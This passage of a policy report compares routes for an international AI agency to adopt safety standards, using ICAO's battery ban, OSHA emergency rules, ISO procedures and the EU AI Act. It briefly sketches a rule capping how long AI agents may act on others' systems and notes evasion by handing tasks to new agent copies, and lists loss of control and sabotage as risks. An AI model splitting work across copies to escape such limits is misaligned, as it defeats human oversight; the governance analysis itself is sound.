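But SAE International's *AS6413 Performance-Based Package Standard for Lithium-Ion Cylindrical Cells as Cargo on Aircraft* (2024) covers only cylindrical cells up to 21 millimetres wide and 70 millimetres long, which excludes the flat cells in most phones. The committee was still working on separate parts for heat and flames from outside the package, which matter a good deal in a cargo fire. Ferguson and Johnson, both officers of the committee, did not expect regulators to adopt the standard until later revisions. They still had to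 find out whether laboratories that had not worked on the test would get consistent results with it.

The standard has some use in the meantime because national authorities can now ask for a recognised test when someone applies to them for an exception to ICAO's battery rules, as AviationPros' *SAE International Publishes Aircraft Guidelines for the Safe Transport of Lithium-Ion Batteries* explains. The standard should be particularly helpful when shippers want to send batteries by cargo aircraft at more than 30% charge. *The New SAE G-27 Packaging Standard and Beyond*, by the packaging manufacturer Americase, points out that no government body has adopted the standard, so no law requires anyone to use it.

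The ban is still in force. Hazmat University's *Lithium Battery Air Transport*, a 2026 compliance guide, lists it among the current restrictions. In March 2026 ICAO's Council approved changes for the 2027–2028 edition, but none of the recommendations in ICAO's *Supplement No. 1* (2026) concerns a packaging standard. Thome's *IATA Releases 2027 Cargo and Ground Operations Manuals* (2026) summarises the main changes to the airlines' own manual for 2027, and these do not include an end to the ban.

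### What an AI agency could learn from the ban

The ban had no expiry date, which was fortunate for passengers. If it had lapsed at the end of 2018, airlines could have started loading batteries again in packages that nobody had shown to be safe. But the delay hurt shippers and some patients. In 2018 the US Congress had to create an exception for replacement medical-device batteries, because cargo aircraft do not serve some remote places every day.

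The standard was late partly because the task was too large. Lithium cells differ in shape, size and chemistry, and the committee finished a standard for only one group of them. ICAO might have had that standard years earlier if it had asked for small cylindrical cells first and set a separate deadline for each other type. The industry was probably also in less of a hurry because it could still send batteries by cargo aircraft. ICAO had announced an expected year, but the committee's members had little to lose by missing it.

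An AI agency could easily repeat this mistake by asking for "a standard on human control" and waiting until the whole standard is finished. It would do better to start by commissioning a test for one kind of agent that works on one kind of system.

The ban also depended on national governments to enforce it. The United States did not put it into its own law until March 2019, almost three years after it took effect internationally, although PHMSA found evidence that airlines were already complying. Congress had ordered the change within 90 days, so PHMSA issued its rule before inviting comments. Most comments were supportive, and PHMSA kept the ban in its final rule, *Hazardous Materials* (2022).

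As opponents had predicted, some people did not comply. PHMSA cites about 306 reports of passenger aircraft carrying lithium batteries that the rules forbade. The figure includes the non-rechargeable batteries that an earlier rule had banned. Without a count from before 2016, nobody can tell whether the newer ban made the problem worse. An AI agency should expect similar evasion. For example, a developer facing an eight-hour limit might split one long task into several short ones, each run by a new copy of the same agent.

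ICAO kept changing its other battery rules while it waited for the permanent standard. It extended the 30% limit to batteries packed with equipment and removed an exception that had made some small shipments less visible to airlines. In March 2026 the Council also approved new limits on the power banks that passengers carry, again by addendum. A temporary rule is easier to accept if the agency can keep adjusting related rules.

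### Emergency rules in US workplace law

ICAO could keep its ban for as long as it wanted, but OSHA, the US workplace regulator, has much tighter limits. The 1970 law that created OSHA lets it issue an emergency temporary standard that takes effect on publication, without the usual notice and comment. It can do so only if workers face "grave danger" from toxic or harmful substances or from new hazards, and the standard is necessary to protect them.

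The published emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA must issue within six months. OSHA therefore has to start work on the replacement at once, as the combined route requires. But six months is very short. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard.

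Courts have read the conditions strictly. OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983. Opponents challenged six of them in court, and only one survived intact. The last of the nine, issued in November 1983, cut the limit for asbestos in workplace air from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. OSHA estimated that six months of protection would eventually save about 80 lives. A federal appeals court blocked the standard in 1984. It thought the estimate too uncertain to use without public comment, and noted that OSHA could have achieved much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules on respirators. OSHA did not issue a permanent standard until June 1986.

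OSHA did not try again until the COVID-19 pandemic, when it issued two emergency standards with quite different results. The first, in June 2021, required hospitals and other healthcare employers to take precautions such as masks and ventilation. OSHA could not finish a permanent version by the short deadline, so it withdrew nearly all of the standard that December, while the Omicron variant was spreading. It abandoned the permanent version in January 2025.

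The second standard, issued in November 2021, covered some 84 million workers at employers with at least 100 workers each. They had to be vaccinated or take a weekly test and wear a mask. One appeals court suspended the standard within days, and another restored it in December. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three, and OSHA withdrew it two weeks later.

The majority held that Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace hazards, not a virus that people could also catch at home, in schools and at sporting events. It said OSHA could have regulated places where the work itself created a special risk, such as laboratories that handle the virus or particularly crowded workplaces. It did not decide whether COVID-19 was a grave danger. The three dissenting judges thought the law plainly covered a disease that spreads among people who work together indoors.

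The founders of an AI agency could avoid some of these disputes by defining an emergency in the mandate. If the test is "grave danger", people can dispute how many deaths are enough, and a new AI hazard may cause none until it suddenly causes very many. It might be better to require that two national institutes independently show that a model can cause a specified kind of serious harm and that no rule in force prevents it. The agency would still have to limit each rule to the hazard it addresses. ICAO banned one kind of shipment on one kind of aircraft, while OSHA's second standard applied to most large workplaces, regardless of the work done there.

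### Handing over a first draft

The agency can save the standards body time by giving it a draft text when it commissions the standard. NIST has been trying this since March 2025 with what it calls "zero drafts". It started the pilot because people who work on AI standards repeatedly told it that they needed some standards urgently and that a wider range of people should help write them.

NIST chooses and refines a topic, then publishes a short concept note or outline, followed by a full draft. It collects comments at each stage, both in writing and at meetings that other organisations can host, so people can contribute without joining a standards committee. Once the draft is well advanced, NIST submits it through the normal channels to a standards body, whose members can change it as they like.

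NIST offered four topics and began with two: the documentation of datasets and models, and the testing and evaluation of AI systems. By March 2026, after a year, it had published outlines and was still writing the full text. It had not started on the other two topics, synthetic content and basic concepts and terms. NIST says the pilot has not yet established how fast the process is. A zero draft can shorten the time a committee spends on its first text, but the committee still has to reach consensus, which is often slower.

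Delegates may also distrust a draft from another country's institute. Those from China or Europe, for example, may be wary of NIST's drafts because NIST describes its AI standards work as a way to secure American leadership. A draft from an agency with many member states might meet less resistance. The agency could take part of the text from its temporary rule, such as the definitions and the list of systems covered, which companies would already have tried out.

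### Handing over a finished text

ISO and the IEC can also adopt a finished text from another organisation through a procedure of their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, which includes SC 42. Consortia use this procedure for what JTC 1 calls publicly available specifications.

The organisation first asks JTC 1 to recognise it as a submitter. It must show, among other things, that it develops its specifications openly, has a policy on patents and will help to maintain the text. It can then submit a specification with a report explaining why the text should become an international standard. The specification skips the drafting stages and goes to the national members, who normally have eight weeks to translate it and twelve weeks to vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.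 The submitter and the members then deal with the comments, and ISO and the IEC publish the standard.

OASIS, a consortium for software standards, used this procedure for OpenDocument, a file format for office documents. It submitted the specification in late 2005, and ISO published it a year later. An ordinary ISO standard takes longer, though OASIS had already spent years on the text. The Linux Foundation has also used the procedure for specifications that help companies track open-source software. These texts mostly concern software and documents, so they are weak evidence that members would accept a contested limit on dangerous AI within 20 weeks.

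A text can also go out of date after it is handed over. The World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, used the procedure in 2012 to make its guidelines on accessibility for disabled people an ISO standard. It published newer editions in 2018 and 2023, but ISO didn't update its version until October 2025, so a regulator that cited the ISO standard just before then would have been two editions behind. An agency that hands over a safety test should therefore agree in advance who will submit each revision, and how soon.

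ISO committees can also publish their own documents as "publicly available specifications" (PAS) when a need is urgent. These are close to temporary standards. A simple majority of the committee's voting members can approve one. It lasts up to three years, and the committee can extend it once, for up to three more. After that, the committee must turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

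ISO published such a document in January 2019 on automated car functions that can be dangerous even when nothing has broken, for example because a camera misreads a scene. A full standard replaced it three and a half years later, in June 2022. A second temporary document, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, appeared in December 2024, so its first three years end in December 2027. The end date works here because the same committee writes both the temporary and permanent versions and can extend the temporary one if the permanent one is late. An end date would be riskier for a ban, since the hazard returns on the day the ban ends.

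### The terms of a temporary AI safety standard

The rule on AI agents from the start of this section might read as follows. The dates and numbers are again invented.

> (1) No developer shall let an agent listed in the annex act on other people's computer systems for more than eight hours unless a named person renews its permission. The time continues to run if the developer passes an unfinished task to another copy of the agent. (2) This rule takes effect on 1 April 2028 and does not apply to agents on a closed test network. (3) A national institute may approve an exception for up to three months if the developer shows that its operators can stop the agent by other means. The institute shall publish its reasons. (4) The agency shall commission a test of whether operators can stop these agents. The standards body shall deliver a draft by 1 August 2028, the results of trials in three laboratories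 by 1 December 2028 and a final text by 1 March 2029. If it misses one of these dates by more than 60 days, the agency may use the unfinished text and give the work to another body. (5) The members shall vote by 1 April 2029 to replace, renew or end this rule, which stays in force until they have voted. Each renewal shall last no longer than a year, and before each one the agency shall publish a report on why the permanent standard is not ready.

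The annex keeps the rule narrow and lets the agency add a new model without rewriting the rest. The second sentence of paragraph 1 deals with the most obvious way around the limit. The agency should publish the rule together with its evidence of the hazard, partly because national courts may have to decide whether the emergency was real.

The exceptions in paragraph 3 let companies continue useful work and would also produce evidence for the permanent test, but a careless institute could approve too many. In a rule on the theft of model weights, the agency should either require a second institute to agree to each exception or allow none.

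Paragraph 4 gives the agency a series of deadlines and a remedy if the standards body misses them, both of which ICAO lacked. The original contract has to give the agency the right to use the unfinished text. Otherwise, the body could own the only draft, and the agency would have to start again.

Paragraph 5 is a compromise between ICAO's open-ended ban and OSHA's six-month limit. A deadlock could keep the rule in force for years, but for a severe hazard that is safer than letting it lapse, as with dated references. For a less serious one, such as poor record-keeping, the agency could instead let the rule lapse unless members renew it.

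## How both routes worked under the EU AI Act

The European Union has tried versions of both routes under its 2024 AI Act. For high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, lawmakers wrote general requirements and left the details to two private standards bodies. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, independent experts drafted a Code of Practice under the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission may write specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver standards.

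Neither EU case is a pure example of its route. Most of the standards the EU needed for high-risk systems did not exist, so it had to commission them, which is slower and riskier than citing a text that officials can already read. The Code is voluntary, whereas an agency's own standard could be binding.

### How a harmonised standard gets its legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard would have to specify how to measure accuracy.

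The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard from the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard, and anyone with an interest can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

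When the Commission cites a European standard, it creates a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. Companies may still comply in other ways. A standard that the Commission has not cited creates no presumption, however good it is.

The Commission reviews a standard against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The Commission can use outside consultants for such reviews, but it decided to use its own staff for this one. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then restrict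 or withdraw the reference. An international agency could copy this safeguard, because it allows governments to undo a bad reference without changing the law.

### Why the first standard took three years

The Commission sent its request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. It asked for standards by April 2025 on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

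In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and the Commission issued an updated request in June. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new deadline as August 2025, which the bodies also missed, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. By that later date, the bodies had finished only one of the standards.

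The Commission had also considered using an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Its officials checked the standard against Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and judged it unsuitable. They found fundamental differences in what the two texts mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to consider effects on people, but a company following it could still be concerned mainly with its own lawsuits or lost sales.

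The Commission was probably less free than an international agency would be to cite ISO/IEC 42001 and add its own requirements, because a company that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity without doing anything more. But the decision meant that companies had to wait for a new standard.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. The working groups would see these drafts and could make final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote that normally follows and deal with any comments in the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the last quarter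 of 2026.

Skipping the vote saves time, but a standard could then gain legal effect with a fault that someone had already pointed out. The Commission's review would be the main remaining protection. An agency that used this shortcut should at least correct errors that affect safety before publication and leave only smaller improvements for the next version.

The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came almost 41 months after the original request. As of October, all the other standards were still in development.

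EN 18286 gives companies a clearer way to comply with Article 17, with requirements on governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". It is a management-system standard, so any presumption of conformity on a hiring tool's accuracy or fairness depends on the standards that are still missing.

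### The postponement of the high-risk rules

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers adopted it on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first set of rules would have applied.

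The late standards were one reason for the postponement. Lawmakers also cited the lack of other guidance and delays in setting up national authorities to supervise the rules. The rules might therefore have been postponed even if the standards had been ready on time.

The rules could legally have taken effect without the standards, because companies may comply by other means. Developers would then have had to decide for themselves what counted as accurate enough, which is the gap Cofone warns about. Lawmakers thought starting on time would raise companies' costs too much. An agency that offers a standard as one optional way to comply should expect similar pressure to postpone the duty if the standard is late.

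The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules start until their design changes significantly. A company that begins selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An international agency that has to postpone a rule should make sure that models released in the meantime are not permanently exempt.

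### The dispute over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about how CEN and CENELEC work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and, in September 2025, asked the Commission detailed questions.

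The Commission's answers, sent in February 2026, show that it knows little about the people who write the standards. JTC 21's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert but not who employs that expert. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in the committee, and their job was to explain the law and watch for problems, not to draft or vote. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who pass on information from a meeting may not, without consent, reveal who said it or who that person works for.

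The Commission refused to release working documents, saying that this would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It accepted that cited standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in the Public.Resource.Org case, but argued that drafts and minutes do not. This may be legally correct, but the important choices are made before a standard can be cited, and outsiders cannot easily find out who argued for them.

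The European Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is some evidence against the claim that industry dominates, but the Commission has no official statistics of its own, and an independent consultant may have industry clients. Only the disclosures that the complainant requested would settle the question.

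On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She addressed the request to the Commission because she has no authority over private bodies, and she cannot force the Commission to comply. An international agency would have more leverage if it required the publication of affiliations in its first contract with a standards body. The EU has found it difficult to add such a requirement after the work began.

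The EU has done better at helping weaker groups take part. It funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions in European standardisation, with grants of about €4.2 million a year in total for all subjects, not only AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness. An agency could afford similar grants, but these organisations told the Commission that long procedures and high costs still make it hard for them to contribute.

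### How independent experts drafted the Code of Practice

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to chair four working groups and write the Code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the group on technical ways of reducing risk. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on the text.

The work began on 30 September 2024. The experts published drafts in November, December and March, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, just over nine months after the start. The Code was late too, missing the Act's deadline of 2 May by ten weeks, but it appeared before model developers' duties began on 2 August 2025.

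The experts had two advantages over JTC 21. There were few of them, and they could decide on the wording without a consensus of national delegations. Companies that disliked the text also had little to gain from delay, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the Code had not been ready by 2 August 2025.

The Code's drafting was more open than JTC 21's, because the public could read every draft and knew who had written it. But developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. An agency that consults developers can expect the same complaint, whichever route it chooses.

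By 1 August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

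### What the safety chapter requires

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments and applies only to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover general-purpose models more widely.

A developer has to write a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess and manage the risks of its models. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, adds safeguards, protects the model's weights and sends the AI Office a report on the model. Outside evaluators normally have to take part in the assessment.

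The Code is most specific about reporting incidents. A developer must send its first report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and within ten days for a death. Outsiders can check whether developers meet these deadlines, and an agency could use them to supplement the OECD's common reporting form, which sets no deadlines.

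The Code's rules on acceptable risk are much looser. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, preferably in terms of what the model can do, and explains why a given tier is acceptable. It also chooses which attackers its security should stop, within certain minimum conditions. As with ISO/IEC 42001, one company could therefore accept a model that another would withhold. The Code is better than the ISO standard in one important respect, because the developer must send its reasoning to a public authority, which can disagree with it.

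The eighth commitment covers who in the company is responsible for managing the risks. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, October 2026), a legal analysis, describes four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might have oversight, the head of research might own the risks of a new model, a chief risk officer might monitor them, and internal auditors might check the others' work. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

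### How the Code has been applied since August 2026

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for the first year, but it gained that power on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code itself imposes no fines, but a signatory that ignores its commitments loses an easy way to show that it complies with the Act.

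The analysis of the eighth commitment shows how much explanation the text still needed 15 months after publication. It covers how to interpret the commitment and what companies should do first, focusing on the four roles because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It ends with practical recommendations, including a detailed checklist for assigning the roles. A formal standard might have included such a checklist from the start, but would probably have taken longer to appear. The agency could reasonably publish the main text first and the checklist later, provided that it has staff to write the checklist.

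Before July 2026, the Commission could have approved the Code through a formal legal act and given it general validity across the EU. Lawmakers removed this power in the Omnibus, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and companies may rely on a code found adequate.

### When the Commission may write the specifications itself

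As a third option, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

The Commission may write its own specifications only if it has first asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard and the request has failed. A request fails if no body accepts it, or if the standard misses its deadline, does not comply with the request, or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none expected "within a reasonable period". The Commission must consult an advisory forum of outside interests, and a committee of member states votes on the text. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal its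 own specifications.

The last condition on timing gives the standards bodies some control over whether the Commission may act. CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline, but as long as they could credibly promise standards by the end of 2026, it was hard to argue that none would arrive within a reasonable period. An agency could avoid such arguments by setting a date after which it may write its own text, whatever the standards body promises.

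The European Commission appears not to have used Article 41 to adopt common specifications so far. In February 2026 it wrote that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead, but that it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. The Omnibus left Article 41 unchanged and listed common specifications among the aids that were not available in time.

The Commission cannot use the article for general-purpose models yet. The first condition is that it make a request to the standards bodies, and as of October 2026 it had not done so, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission pointed developers to the Code instead.

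The EU has more experience with common specifications for medical devices, where the conditions for writing them are looser than under the AI Act. The Commission may write them when harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, or to address a public health concern. In July 2022 it adopted specifications for high-risk laboratory tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis. They include performance standards with a limit, a method and a sample size. For example, to show that an HIV screening test does not give too many false positives, a manufacturer must try it on samples from at least 5,000 blood donors, and at least 99.5% of the uninfected donors must test negative.

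But officials can be late too. The 2022 specifications appeared about six weeks after the new law on laboratory tests began to apply. Another set, for products such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers, was due by May 2021 but did not appear until December 2022. The HIV specifications also had a great advantage over anything an AI agency could write now. Laboratories had decades of experience with HIV tests and could usually tell whether a sample was infected, whereas nobody can tell as reliably whether a model would help a determined terrorist.

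### A fair comparison of the two routes

The Code took nine months from its formal start, and the first cited standard took almost 41 months from its own. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the Commission requested the standards before the law was final and had to update its request afterwards. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. The Code followed almost exactly one year later, and CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 exactly two years after the Act appeared. The Code was still clearly faster, especially since it was complete and the set of standards was not.

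| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk systems in many industries | General-purpose models; for the safety chapter, only the most capable |
| Who drafts | A committee of experts appointed mainly by national standards bodies | 13 experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Who approves | CEN and CENELEC, then the Commission | The Commission, taking account of the member states' views |
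| Legal effect | Presumption of conformity after citation | A way to show compliance, without a presumption |
| From the Act to the first finished text | 24 months | 12 months |
| Position in October 2026 | One standard cited, the rest in development | Complete, with guidance still appearing |

The tasks were also very different. JTC 21 has to write requirements that suit both a hospital's diagnostic software and a bank's credit scoring. Thousands of companies may have to apply those requirements without asking anyone what they mean. The safety chapter concerns a few developers, who can discuss an unclear passage with the AI Office. A harmonised standard also shifts part of the burden of proof to the regulator, which gives its drafters good reason to be more careful.

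The Code would probably fail the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. It lets developers choose their risk tiers, while a harmonised standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices. It also includes a commitment on staff, money and computing power, but a harmonised standard should normally avoid dealing with a company's resources. EN 18286 also deals with the organisation, but Article 17 of the Act calls for that. The experts drafted the Code quickly partly because they did not have to agree on a limit or a repeatable test.

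However, the standards bodies had not produced these for high-risk systems either. Their slower procedure had so far yielded one management-system standard, and the public knows less about who wrote it than about who wrote the Code. The European experience therefore favours a small group of named experts, working to a deadline with a public authority ready to take over, when the hazard is urgent and there are few developers. It gives no reason to expect the same group to do well with ten subjects and thousands of companies.

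The EU case also provides little evidence about referring to a finished standard, since the EU rejected the main candidate and commissioned a new one. A more direct comparison of the two routes may become possible if the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on general-purpose models. If they started from the Code, their changes would show how much a formal committee adds to a text that experts wrote in nine months.

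## Choosing the route: criteria, a calculation and three worked cases

The EU took different routes for different kinds of AI system, and an international agency would probably also have to choose separately for each safety need. It can choose by working through five steps in order and stopping at the first whose condition is met.

### The decision in order

| Step | Condition | What the agency does | Who has to prove the condition |
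|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A standard is robust enough and can apply by the deadline | Refers to it | Whoever wants the agency to rely on the standard |
| 2 | A standard falls short, but added requirements can repair it | Refers to it and supplements it | The agency's staff |
| 3 | Nothing adequate will be ready in time, and the harm is grave | Issues a temporary standard and commissions a permanent one | The agency at first; later, any developer that wants an exception |
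| 4 | No trusted body will take the hazard on | Writes and keeps its own standard | The agency's staff |
| 5 | The need is not urgent | Commissions a standard and waits | Whoever wants to wait |

The last column matters because the evidence will often be inconclusive, and the agency then needs to know which way to decide.

A standards body that wants the agency to cite its text should have to show that the text is robust enough, since the body has the trial results and the record of objections. If there is real doubt that a test measures the hazard, the agency should treat the test as invalid. Citing a standard by mistake can be worse than citing none, because people stop looking for a solution.

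When an existing standard has faults that additions can repair, the agency writes the additions, so its staff should show that the combined text is robust enough. Officials who want to write a new standard instead should have to name a fault that additions cannot repair. Without that requirement, an agency with a drafting department would probably find reasons to write new standards even when additions would be enough.

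A temporary standard restricts companies before they have had much chance to comment, so the agency should first have to prove that the hazard is grave. Once the rule is in force, a developer that wants an exception should have to prove that its own precautions work, because it knows its models best. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, recommends a similar division of the burden of proof for the whole industry. A developer whose models reach certain capabilities would have to make "a strong argument" that the models are safe, and outside bodies would decide whether it was good enough. Anthropic also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

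Before the agency writes a permanent standard, it should have to show that it asked other organizations to write it. It could publish the request, allow 60 days for answers and explain why it turned down any organization that volunteered. If the hazard is grave, the agency can issue a temporary standard while it drafts the permanent one.

Waiting comes last because an agency can easily end up waiting without deciding to. Anyone who proposes waiting should have to estimate the harm that will occur before the standard arrives and set a date for reconsidering.

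### A calculation of expected harm

Sometimes several routes are open, and the agency has to compare a weak standard now with a stronger one later. A simple formula can help:

Expected harm = *h*·*t* + *h*·(1 − *e*)·(*H* − *t*)

Here *h* is the harm per month without a standard, *t* is the number of months until the standard applies, *e* is the share of the harm the standard prevents once it applies, and *H* is the number of months the agency looks ahead. The first term is the harm before the standard applies, and the second is the harm that still occurs afterwards.

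The numbers in the following example are invented. The harm is 10 units a month, and the agency looks five years ahead, so *h* = 10 and *H* = 60. Without any standard, the harm would total 600 units.

| Route | *t* | *e* | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to a weak existing standard | 3 | 0.2 | 30 + 8 × 57 | 486 |
| Wait for a standards body | 36 | 0.8 | 360 + 2 × 24 | 408 |
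| Write an own standard | 12 | 0.6 | 120 + 4 × 48 | 312 |
| Issue a temporary standard, replaced at month 36 | 6, then 36 | 0.4, then 0.8 | 60 + 6 × 30 + 2 × 24 | 288 |

The temporary standard followed by a permanent one does best here, but a better existing standard would beat it. With *t* = 3, the existing standard leads to a harm of 30 + 570 × (1 − *e*), which is less than 288 once *e* exceeds about 0.55. An agency should not reject an existing standard just because somebody could write a stricter one. It should first check whether a few added requirements could raise *e* from 0.2 to 0.55.

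The result also depends on whether the permanent standard arrives on time. If it replaces the temporary one at month *T* instead of month 36, the harm is 144 + 4*T*. At month 42 the harm is 312, the same as for the agency's own standard, so a six-month delay removes the advantage. ICAO waited about six years longer than it had expected for its battery standard.

The agency could also be late, and each month of delay to its own standard would add 6 units of harm. A 16-month delay, which is how long the EU deferred its high-risk rules according to Brookings, would raise the harm from 312 to 408, no better than waiting for the standards body. If the agency followed the IAEA's ordinary procedure, which takes at least 31.5 months, the harm would be at least 429.

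A longer time horizon favours stronger standards over quicker ones. If the agency looked more than nine years ahead, waiting for the standards body would be better than writing its own standard, because the benefits of the stronger standard would have time to outweigh the delay.

### What the formula leaves out

A large standard might cost about $5 million to write, according to the earlier rough estimate based on the IAEA's plans. In the example, the agency's own standard prevents 174 more units of harm than the weak existing one, so it is worth writing if preventing a unit of harm is worth more than about $29,000. That is easily true if a unit is a death, but perhaps not if it is a badly kept record. The formula also ignores what companies and their customers lose when a crude rule stops harmless work, which is a particular problem with temporary standards.

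**Conflict between standards.** If companies cannot tell which of two standards takes precedence, they will follow both less well. If this confusion lowered the temporary standard's *e* from 0.4 to 0.3, the harm would rise from 288 to 318, and the agency's own standard would become the better choice.

The formula keeps the monthly harm, *h*, constant, but AI hazards may grow as models improve. If harm starts at 10 units a month and doubles every year, the temporary route leads to about 1,587 units over five years, waiting to 2,043, the agency's own standard to 2,251, and the weak existing standard to 4,300. Waiting becomes better than the agency's own standard because most of the harm falls in the last two years, when the standards body's stronger text is in force. This result depends on the text working equally well on models released years after it was written, which is doubtful.

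**Uncertain effectiveness.** Nobody can estimate *e* precisely for a new hazard. The agency's own standard would score higher than the temporary route if its *e* were just over 0.65 instead of 0.6. The agency should therefore treat 312 and 288 as a tie and decide on other grounds, such as whether a trusted body has accepted the commission. The weak existing standard is more clearly worse, since its *e* would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.5 to match the agency's own.

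Fort judges the maturity of a possible standard by whether research provides enough evidence to standardise it and perhaps enforce it. That evidence may become harder to gather for some hazards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI, and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

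The formula also averages over outcomes, so it gives the same result for a certain loss of 10 units and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000. Governments may reasonably give up more to avoid the larger loss if nobody could recover from it.

### Organisational risk management

An agency that wants every frontier developer to assign responsibilities, assess its risks and keep records should refer to ISO/IEC 42001 and supplement it with a list of risks and a rule on what the certificate must cover.

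The list could draw on Anthropic's policy, which names four kinds of capability that call for stronger precautions: helping to make known types of chemical or biological weapons, helping to invent new ones, sabotaging organisations that rely heavily on AI, and automating research. For automated research, the policy recommends that developers also guard against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. This safeguard would be a valuable addition to ISO/IEC 42001, which relies on top management to oversee the system.

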